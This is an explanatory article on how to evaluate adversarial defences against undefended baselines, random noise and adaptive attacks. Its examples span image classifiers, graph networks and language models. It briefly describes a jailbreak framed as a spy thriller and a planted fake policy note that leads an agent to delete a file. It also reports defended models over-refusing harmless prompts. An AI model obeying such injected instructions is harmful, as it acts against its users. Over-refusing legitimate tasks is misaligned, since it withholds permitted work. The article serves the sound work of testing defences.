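# Baselines for detecting adversarial defences that are ineffective or disabled

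## What a defence must show, and against what

An adversarial defence is a change that developers make to a machine-learning system so that attacks on it fail. They can change the model, its training, the processing of its inputs, or the software around it. A guardrail, for instance, is a separate filter that inspects a language model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Many of the defences that researchers have proposed turned out to leave the system no better protected than before. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concluded in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, that most papers proposing a defence are quickly shown to be incorrect.

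A useless defence is easy to miss because a test attack can fail against it, just as it can against a good one. Telling them apart requires baselines. A baseline is a system or procedure that a defence or an attack must beat before it deserves credit for an effect. The most basic one is the undefended model, which is the same system with the defence removed and everything else unchanged.

### The attacks

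An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, usually by very little, so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007. That is the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, so the photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels the altered copy a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the result.

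Such small changes work because they add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and the attacker can change each one slightly in whichever direction pushes the model towards a mistake. In a simple linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, changes of size ε shift the output by ε × m × n, so when n is large the total can be large even though each change is too small to see. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's guide to the field, lists cases in which altered images led vision systems to read stop signs as speed limit signs.

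Language models can be attacked with ordinary text. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the developer trained the model to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a successful jailbreak in which the attacker asked for a list of ways to make "disruptive materials" and presented the list as a document in a spy thriller.

In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Nasr and colleagues tested an injection in the form of a note about a supposed company policy that required anyone rescheduling a meeting to delete a certain file. An assistant with access to the calendar and the files could read the note while moving a meeting, and delete the file.

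### The threat model and the perturbation budget

No defence stops every attack, so developers have to specify what theirs should stop. They do this with a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, since nobody can properly test the developers' claims without one.

An attacker's goal depends on the application. An attacker on an image classifier may want any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

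Researchers distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, including its weights, from black-box attackers, who can do little more than send it inputs and see its outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input can serve as such a secret.

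The attacker's powers are usually defined by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Researchers mostly measure this change in one of two ways. Under the ℓ∞ measure, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 measure, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set standard budgets for a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so 8/255 allows a shift of eight brightness levels. These budgets are small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

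An attack that exceeds the perturbation budget does not refute the defence's claim, which covers only attacks within the budget, but it may show that the claim is too narrow to be very useful. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers do not keep to pixel budgets. They defend using the budgets because a model that fails under such a tight limit will almost certainly also fail against attackers with more freedom.

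Jailbreaks and prompt injections have no comparable budget, since the attacker can write any text that fits in the model's input. The threat model therefore depends on what the attacker wants, what they know and which text they control. Nasr and colleagues add that testers should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power, and they would not call a defence secure if a GPU cluster could break it in a day.

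### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried on each one. An input counts as correct only if every attack on it fails, and the average over all inputs comes afterwards:

robust accuracy = mean over inputs x of [ minimum over attacks a of correct(a(x)) ]

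Here a(x) is the input x after attack a, and correct(·) is 1 if the model gives the right label and 0 otherwise.

Robust accuracy takes the worst case over attacks for each image, then averages over images. Suppose a model classifies ten clean images correctly, attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on images 4 to 7. A table with one row per attack would show 60% accuracy for each. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image, so only images 8 to 10 count as correct, and robust accuracy is 30%. AutoAttack, the standard test behind RobustBench, runs four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the inputs on which the earlier attacks failed, so it also counts an image as correct only if all four attacks fail.

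Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the outcome they want. For classifiers, it carries nearly the same information as robust accuracy. If the attacker attacks only inputs that the model already classifies correctly, and any wrong label counts as success, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). A model with 90% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has 45% robust accuracy.

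The usual measure for language models is attack success rate, which depends more on judgement. Each reply has to be judged harmful enough to count, often by another model, which attackers can also fool. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand for this reason. Testers also define an "attempt" differently. One may send a single fixed prompt, while another may count a search of several hundred rounds as one attempt.

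### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on image classifiers are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and on the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel value the direction of change that would make the answer worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the procedure:

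1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has left the budget, pull it back to the edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising, then try again from other starting points.

One round is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where L is the loss, y is the correct label and Π is the projection. A single full-sized step from the original image is the older fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda image.

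The loss surface has many separate peaks, so PGD could get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They also used PGD in a defence called adversarial training, which trains the model on the altered images that the attack produces.

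PGD transfers poorly to language models because text is made of separate words, which can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable and had more success with automated search, reinforcement learning and human volunteers.

### Upper and lower bounds

Ideally, robust accuracy would cover every change the budget allows, including those nobody has tried. Croce and colleagues point out that calculating this for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Testers therefore run the attacks they have. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that input, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that another would work.

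Adding an attack to the test can make a correctly classified input count as misclassified, but never the reverse. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and it can be far too high if the attack is weak. If an attack leaves every input unchanged, measured robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, however ineffective the defence is.

For some networks, researchers can prove that no change within the budget alters the label of a given input. The share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. If proofs cover 30% of inputs and the best attack leaves 60% correct, robust accuracy is between 30% and 60%. Croce and colleagues note that the proven figure is often far too low, especially when the developers did not train the network with proofs in mind. A proof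 also covers only the inputs that someone checked, not future ones.

Most defences come without proofs, which makes it hard for their developers to show that they work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a critic needs only one working attack, while the defender has to show that no attack can work. Testing can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

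### Gradient masking, static attacks and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead or stall attacks even though adversarial examples still exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it geometrically, as a local gradient that is not usefully aligned with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

A defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always rounds to the same level, so the loss does not change, the gradient is zero, and PGD stays at its starting point. A slightly larger change, still within the budget, can move pixels to a different level and reach the classifier. The defence therefore leaves the adversarial example in place but stops PGD from finding it. Random changes to the input and very long chains of computation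 can have a similar effect.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose developers all claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models the developers had chosen. The one-step method is especially likely to overstate robustness. Carlini and colleagues warn that a weak form of adversarial training can produce near-perfect results against it through gradient masking alone.

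Masking defeats attacks that are not designed around the defence. A static attack is fixed in advance, such as a list of known jailbreaks sent to a language model. Researchers design an adaptive attack to break a particular defence, using full knowledge of how it works. For example, they might replace the defence's rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

Attack success rates can be much higher under adaptive attacks than on static benchmarks. Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection, had an attack success rate of 2% on a static benchmark. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same setting with an adaptive search. They tested 12 defences in all and exceeded 90% against most of them, although the majority originally had reported rates near zero.

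Adaptive attacks do not always succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in application code, which checked replies before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This result is still only an upper bound on the filter's robustness, but it comes from a serious attempt to break it.

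### The effect of a defence

The effect of a defence is the robust accuracy that it adds:

effect = robust accuracy of the defended model − robust accuracy of the undefended model, each under the strongest attack found against it

A defence's measured benefit depends on the attack used to test it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on one-step adversarial examples of handwritten digits, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This gain of 71.5 percentage points was measured against the one-step method. It could be far smaller against a stronger attack, which might cause the trained network to make many more errors.

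MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals, has a RobustBench entry where it appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack but reduced it under a stronger attack. Adding it to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, an apparent gain of 1.57 points. An adaptive version of PGD then lowered the figure to 73.10%, which is 0.61 points below the model without the add-on. Another model, on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, showed a gain of 2.11 points under AutoAttack but a loss of 0.41 points under the strongest attack.

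Losses this small are weak evidence that MeanSparse does harm. Both terms in the formula are upper bounds, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and more work on attacking the undefended model could lower its figure too. It is safer to conclude that the apparent gain has disappeared. A fair test needs similar attack effort on both models, and a defence's developers have an incentive to stop attacking their own model early.

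For language models, the same calculation uses attack success rates, and the effect is the rate without the defence minus the rate with it. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that paraphrasing prompts cut the rate from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, an effect of 40 points. On Mistral-7B, the rate rose from 50% to 60%. The scores come from a provisional, rule-based judge, so the ten-point rise may mean little, but these results don't show that paraphrasing protects Mistral-7B.

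The formula leaves out any accuracy a defence loses on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 points lower on average, depending on the benchmark, and papers on robust models rarely report that gap.

Each kind of baseline tests something different. Comparison with the undefended model shows whether the defence has any effect. Random noise is a check on whether an attack or a defence does better than chance. Comparison with established defences shows whether a new one improves on what people can already use, and an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system, shows which part is responsible for the result. Adaptive attacks test whether the protection holds against an attacker who knows about it. Testers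 also need a positive control, a case in which a working attack is bound to succeed, to check that the attack itself works.

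## Comparison with the undefended model

The measured effect of a defence depends as much on the undefended model's robust accuracy as on the defended model's, but developers tend to concentrate on the defended model. If they tune the undefended model poorly, or attack it harder than the defended one, a defence that does nothing can seem to work.

### Building a fair baseline

The defended and undefended models should differ only in the defence. They need the same architecture, training data and software, and the same effort in tuning settings such as the learning rate and layer size. If developers try fifty settings for their defence and use the defaults for the baseline, part of the gain they measure may come from the tuning.

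Many defences are added to a network that has already had adversarial training. The right baseline is then the same network without the add-on. Networks without adversarial training often have close to 0% accuracy under PGD, so comparing against one would make robustness from the training look like an effect of the add-on.

A defence can also change a system in ways unrelated to security. *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks* (2025) tests agents that operate a phone's apps. As a defence, the testers added a sentence to the prompt telling the agents to ignore irrelevant notifications. In one set-up, the model GLM-4V-Plus then completed 17% of its tasks, compared with 3% in the baseline without any attack. The testers suspect that the sentence happened to help the model follow written instructions. Adding a harmless sentence to the baseline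 prompt would help check this.

Testers should build a separate attack for each model, because adversarial examples made on one model often work less well on another. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measures this using stand-in models, on which an attacker prepares altered images to use against the real target. On CIFAR-10, images from undefended stand-ins cut the accuracy of undefended targets by about 49 points more than images from the most effective defended stand-in. Against defended targets, images from even the least effective defended stand-in cut accuracy by 4.6 points more than images from undefended ones. These figures are averages, and two of the attacks did not follow this pattern on ImageNet.

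For language models, the attack success rates of the defended and undefended models have to be measured with the same procedure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates are apples-to-oranges. The undefended baselines in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) show that the procedure alone can make a large difference. On one model, the jailbreak method ReNeLLM succeeded in 63% of single attempts, but in 95% of cases when the attacker could use the full query allowance. If a developer took the 95% as a baseline and then tested a defence with single attempts, a defence that did nothing would appear to cut the rate by 32 percentage points.

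### An example with four measurements

In a hypothetical example, a team adds a filter to an adversarially trained image classifier to clean up each image before classification. The team uses a separate network to create one set of altered images, then tests the classifier on them with and without the filter. It then builds a new attack for each of these two models, using full knowledge of that model.

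| Robust accuracy (invented) | Replayed attack | Purpose-built attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 58% | 50% |
| Defended model | 74% | 44% |
| Apparent effect of the filter | +16 points | −6 points |

The filter seems to raise accuracy by 16 points under the replayed attack, but it lowers it by 6 points under the purpose-built attacks. The replayed images were made against a third network that had no filter, so they were not designed to survive filtering. The purpose-built attack on the defended model searches for changes that still work after filtering, and it lowers that model's accuracy by a further 30 points. The undefended model loses only 8 more points.

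Developers can get an even more flattering figure by mixing the columns: they attack the undefended model directly (50%), save the altered images and replay them to the defended model. If it scored 74% on those too, the apparent gain would be 24 points. The opposite mix, which compares the defended model's 44% with the undefended model's 58%, would exaggerate the harm. The effect of the defence is the difference in the purpose-built column, unless a replayed image fools a model that its purpose-built attack failed to fool. Any such image also counts as a failure for that model.

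### Chance differences and paired tests

Even a fair comparison has a margin of error, since testers can try only a limited number of inputs. Suppose an attack succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts on the undefended model and 9 of 100 on the defended one. The defence seems to have cut the rate by 3 points. If the two sets of attempts are separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 100) ≈ 0.043

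or 4.3 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, from −5.5 to +11.5 points. The results therefore fit a defence that helps considerably, and they also fit one that does harm. At these rates, testers would need about 800 attempts on each model before a gap of 3 points was as large as two standard errors. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier statistical work that small evaluations of language models give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons.

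Testers can often compare the two models much more precisely by attacking both on the same inputs and counting the inputs on which the results differ. For example, the undefended model might classify 500 of 1,000 attacked images correctly and the defended model 480. If the models had been tested on separate samples of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 percentage points, so the 2-point loss could easily be chance.

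Now suppose that both models are right on 460 images and both are wrong on 480. Only the undefended model is right on 40, and only the defended model is right on 20. The 940 images on which they agree cannot show which model is better. If the defence made no difference, the other 60 should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time, so there is fairly good evidence that the defence does harm. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. The standard error of the paired difference is

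√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b and c are the numbers of images that only one of the models gets right, and n is the number of images. Here it is 0.8 points.

The standard error depends on how many images only one of the models classifies correctly, which the accuracies alone do not show. With the same 500 and 480 correct answers, there might have been 420 such images, split 220 to 200. The standard error would then be about 2 points, and the loss could again be due to chance. Testers should therefore publish the result for every input, or at least these two counts.

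A paired test accounts only for variation from the choice of inputs. Results also vary when developers retrain a model with a different random seed or rerun a randomised attack, so testers need several runs too.

### Graph neural networks

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) made an unusually thorough comparison of defences with an undefended model. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph by combining information about each node with information about its neighbours. In a citation graph, for example, the nodes are papers, the links are citations, and the task may be to sort the papers by field. The attacker adds or removes links, and the perturbation budget is the number of links they may change.

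The undefended model was a graph convolutional network (GCN), which takes a weighted average over each node's neighbours. The researchers sorted 49 published defences by method and chose seven, most of them the most cited in their category. They chose these before running any experiments, so they could not pick the easy targets. They left out adversarial training, partly because attacking it in this setting takes a lot of computing.

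*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* reports that many defences did badly with their developers' own settings. The researchers therefore tuned each defence for robustness against adaptive attacks while holding its clean accuracy steady, and they tuned the undefended GCN in the same way. According to the paper's appendix, tuning substantially improved the GCN and most of the defences. Leaving the GCN untuned would have made the defences look better than they were.

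Each model faced attacks that changed the graph before training (poisoning) and after it (evasion). Some attacks aimed to lower accuracy on the whole test set, and others targeted single nodes. The researchers used two small datasets, Cora ML and Citeseer, and repeated every experiment on five splits of the data. For each budget, meaning the number of links the attacker could change, they ran several attacks and kept the lowest accuracy that any of them produced. This gave one curve per model, showing how accuracy fell as the budget grew.

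To compare whole curves, the researchers measured the area under each one. For attacks on the whole test set they needed a point at which to stop, since accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows. They used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network that looks only at each node's own features. Changing links cannot affect it, although its clean accuracy is lower. Once an attack has pushed a graph network below the MLP, the user would do better to throw the graph away. The measure is

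RAUC = ∫ (c(b) − a) db, from b = 0 to b = b₀

where c(b) is the model's accuracy at budget b, a is the accuracy of the MLP, and b₀ is the budget at which the two are equal. The researchers rescaled it so that 0 matches the MLP and 1 means perfect accuracy.

They also tried each model's strongest attacks on all the other models. The table gives the scores on Cora ML for evasion attacks on the whole test set.

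| Model | RAUC, attack built for the GCN | RAUC, attack built for this model |
|---|---|---|
| GCN (undefended) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| GRAND | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| RGCN | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ProGNN | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.28 | 0.02 |

When the researchers replayed attacks built for the GCN, all seven defences outperformed it. Against attacks built for each model, Soft-Median-GDC still clearly outperformed the GCN, three defences were within 0.02 of it, and three did worse.

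Results in the other settings were similar. On average, adaptive attacks lowered the area measures by 40% compared with the usual non-adaptive ones, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the GCN, and most of the rest performed about the same as it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their developers had reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora ML, so even a real gain may not carry over to another graph.

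SVD-GCN replaces the table of links with a simplified version that keeps only the strongest patterns, because an earlier attack had mostly disturbed the weaker ones. The new attack connected nodes that already had many links. These nodes shape the strongest patterns, so the simplified table kept the changes. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML fell to 24% when the attacker changed 2.5% of the links before training, and to 9% when the attacker changed 5% after training.

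The undefended GCN was slightly less robust than it appeared under the attack built for it. Under poisoning, its RAUC was 0.12 against that attack but 0.10 against one built for ProGNN. This was the only case of the 16 in which a transferred attack did better than the model's own. Testers should therefore try transferred attacks on the undefended model as well.

All these scores are upper bounds on robustness, but the comparison probably favours the defences. According to the appendix, several research groups had developed attacks specifically for the GCN, so its score is probably closer to its true robustness. There is less evidence for larger graphs. On a graph of 169,000 papers, a defence called Cosine-GCN did slightly worse than the GCN under an adaptive attack, but this was a single run.

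### Defences that adapt at test time

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine defences that do extra computation on each input. Some adjust the image before classifying it, which their developers call purification, and others adjust the model. "Adaptive" in the title refers to this adjustment, not the attacks.

Developers had applied five of the nine defences to networks that were already robust. The table compares each of these networks with and without the defence. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

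| Test-time defence | Robust accuracy its developers reported | Network without it | Network with it | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (adds a layer that solves a differential equation) | 57.8% | 53.9% | 52.2% | 2× |
| HD (shifts the image to raise the loss for all classes) | 65.7% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary (raises the model's confidence in its first guess) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
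| AID-purifier (removes signs of tampering that a second network detects) | 52.7% | 49.3% | 43.8% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification (makes altered copies of the image agree) | 63.8% | 59.4% | 58.4% | 407× |

None of the five defences improved on its underlying network, and four scored lower. Most of these tests used 1,000 images. The difference between two accuracies measured on separate samples of that size has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the losses of 1 to 2 points for SODEF, HD and contrastive purification could be chance. HD also made almost no difference on two other networks. But SODEF also scored lower under an ℓ2 budget and on a larger network, so a small real loss is more likely in its case.

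AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain by chance, and it also lost 5.1 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 results follow the pattern of the invented example. The plain network scored 49.3% under direct attack. When the testers ran the purified version on images altered to fool the plain network, it scored 56.0%, an apparent gain of 6.7 points. A direct attack on the purified version reduced its score to 43.8%.

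On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, AID-purifier scored 29.1% against its baseline's 10.5%, but the baseline was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can reach more than 40% on this dataset, so a better undefended model would have beaten the defended one.

The anti-adversary defence adds no robustness, almost by design, because it makes the classifier more confident in whatever label it has already chosen without changing that label. It masks the gradients and stalls attacks that rely on confidence scores. When the testers used an attack that needs only the final label, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

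The other four defences raised robust accuracy, but from undefended baselines of 0% to 7.7%. The largest gain was from 0% to 33.7%, and the other three defences ended below 13%. Croce and colleagues consider all four uncompetitive with ordinary robust networks, which are also faster to run.

### Black-box attacks on image classifiers

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can train a copy of it, make adversarial examples on the copy, and submit them to the real model. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020) used this approach on nine defences. In the adaptive version, the attacker labels training images by querying the defended model, so the copy also learns to imitate the defence.

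The researchers scored each defence relative to the undefended model as Aᵢ = Dᵢ − V, where Dᵢ is the share of adversarial examples that defence i handles correctly and V is the same share for the undefended model. With the strongest adaptive attacker, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points under every attack on CIFAR-10. Seven also gained less than 25 points on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

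The table shows three defences on CIFAR-10 under the attack that worked best on the undefended model, a variant of PGD with momentum. ADP combines three networks and trains them to differ in their incorrect predictions. k-WTA keeps only the largest activations in each layer, and ECOC uses several networks to predict the label as a codeword in an error-correcting code.

| Attacker's share of the training data | Undefended accuracy | ADP | k-WTA | ECOC |
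|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | −6.2 | −1.8 | +14.0 |
| 25% | 59.7% | −18.5 | −25.8 | −18.3 |
| 50% | 42.6% | −19.9 | −24.1 | −14.5 |
| 75% | 39.2% | −21.6 | −24.3 | −16.3 |
| 100% | 25.9% | −11.2 | −12.4 | −3.0 |

The full results contain 1,872 such differences, so some small negative scores would appear by chance even if no defence did any harm. But most losses in this table are large, and they recur as the attacker's share of the data changes.

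The comparisons were not equally fair, however. Mahmood and colleagues built k-WTA in PyTorch and the undefended model in Keras, and k-WTA's clean accuracy was 5.3 points lower. They attribute its worse results to this gap and not necessarily to the defence. The gap seems too small to explain a loss of 24 points, but testing this would require an undefended network built in PyTorch. ECOC used smaller networks than the baseline. ADP gives the clearest evidence of harm, since it used the same architecture as the undefended model and had slightly higher clean accuracy. They had no adequate explanation for ADP's losses.

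Some gains on the same measure were large. BUZz, which rejects an image unless eight classifiers agree on its label, gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacker but lost 17 points of clean accuracy. Three of the four people who ran this study had also helped to design BUZz, so an independent test would be useful.

### Guardrails and prompt defences

A defence for a language model can have almost no effect against one attack but help against another, so comparing it with the undefended model on a single attack can be misleading. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated jailbreaking method, succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended agent and 97.9% of the time with Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta. The same guardrail cut the success rate of X-Teaming, another automated method, from 50% to 39.9%.

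*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* includes a guardrail, XG, that gave no protection in some settings. One attack succeeded in every case on both target models, with or without XG. Another attack, ReNeLLM, succeeded 96% of the time on one model with XG and 95% without it. All these rates are whole percentages, which would fit about 100 test requests. At that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so the one-point increase is not evidence that XG made the model more vulnerable. Two other guardrails reduced the same 95% rate to 41% and 35%.

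Some defences that only add text to the prompt have done much worse than no defence. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) tests a simple injection attack that tries to make a model pass on phishing content. On Llama3-8B, the attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence, and 45.2% and 71.0% of the time with two prompt defences, abbreviated Ins and Rem. Even if each rate came from only 100 attempts, the standard errors of these increases would be under 7 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A third prompt defence lowered the rate to 18.6%, and two defences that retrain the model lowered it below 1%.

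The harm depended on the model. Rem also raised the rate on Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, but only by 3.2 and 1.6 points. Ins made almost no difference on either. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, the sentence about ignoring notifications raised the attack success rate in more models than it lowered it. A warning may draw a model's attention to the planted text, but this is a guess.

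### How a defence can do harm

The most direct reason for a defence to score below the undefended model is that it lowers clean accuracy. An attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues tested feature distillation, a defence that compresses images to remove an attacker's changes, and found that it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.5 points. Under an attack so weak that the undefended model still got 92.3% right, feature distillation scored 24.8 points lower than that model. Most of that loss probably came from images that it would have got wrong without any attack. Random transformations can lower clean accuracy even more, and one defence that used them lost 44 points.

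Language models can lose usefulness in the same way. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes models trained to reject injected instructions. When a prompt contained two harmless tasks, the models often refused the second merely because of its position, in up to 90% of cases. They also refused harmless prompts more often when the prompts contained a single word common in attacks.

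*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tests models with and without each defence on the same 1,168 examples. It measures whether a model still processes text that contains an injection properly, for instance by translating it, or ignores the text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the defence SecAlign raised the share of examples that the model processed properly by 16.8 percentage points. DefensiveTokens lowered that share by 12.5 points and raised the share in which the model ignored the text by 46 points. Both defences made the model more secure, but a user who needed the text would be worse off with DefensiveTokens than with no defence.

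A defence can also add a component that the attacker can exploit. With SVD-GCN, for example, the attacker could choose links that the simplification step would preserve. Purification has a similar weakness. HD may shift an image by up to 8/255, the same budget as the attacker's, so the classifier can receive an image 16/255 away from the original. An attacker who can predict the shift can choose changes that make it push the image towards a wrong label. Even if the attacker doesn't exploit the shift, HD can cause errors by moving a correctly classified image across a nearby class boundary.

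Finally, a defence can undo some of the benefit of robust training. Adversarial training teaches a network to handle images changed within a fixed budget, and a purifier may move images outside that budget. SODEF replaces the final layer of an adversarially trained network with new layers, which may explain why the network's robustness dropped slightly. When a graph has been poisoned, developers have only the altered graph to train on. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* warns in its appendix that robust training, which teaches a model to give stable answers around that graph, could reinforce the attack.

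## Random noise as a baseline

Random noise takes little compute to generate and isn't designed to exploit or protect a particular model. Testers can use it in place of an attack, to check that an optimised attack finds more errors than random guessing. They can measure a model's accuracy under noise, because a real gain in robustness usually improves this accuracy too. They can also use noise in place of a defence, to see whether the proposed mechanism does anything that noise would not.

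### Noise as an attack

A noise attack adds a random change of the allowed size to the input, checks the predicted label and tries again. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it from finding errors. Carlini and colleagues recommend 10,000 or more draws per input. If noise fools the model on inputs where the optimised attack failed, the optimised attack is not working properly and the measured robust accuracy is too high. For a more thorough search, they suggest a few hundred thousand draws on each of about a hundred inputs. The tester starts far from the original image and, after each error, samples only at smaller distances.

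Random noise is a very weak attack on images, so a working attack should beat it easily. In a linear model with n weights of size m, an attacker who changes each input value by ε can shift the output by ε × m × n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the output by only ε × m × √n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the optimised shift is about 55 (√3,072) times the typical random one. The best of 10,000 random draws gives about 3.9 times the typical shift, which is only 7% of the optimised shift. A million draws would raise this to 9%.

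Beating random noise is only a minimal test of an optimised attack. If random noise causes no errors, that is also only weak evidence that the defence works. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker would look for it deliberately.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, made random search more powerful by confining it to a small slice of the space of possible images. Each slice let an image change in one to six chosen directions, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Within each slice they compared an evenly spaced grid, the same number of random points, and PGD. The table shows the share of known vulnerable images that each search found. The defence is k-WTA, one of the nine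 that Mahmood and colleagues tested.

| Model | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-WTA | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

Random points also beat a single run of PGD on the undefended network, so beating a single run is not by itself a sign of gradient masking. With ten starts, though, PGD found every vulnerable image on that network. On k-WTA, PGD with ten starts still found slightly fewer than the random points did, and with twenty starts it found fewer than the grid did. The k-WTA network still made the errors, but its gradients were a poor way to find them.

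### Noise as a diagnostic

Testers can also add noise much larger than the perturbation budget and measure the model's error rate. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) shows how this error rate relates to the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

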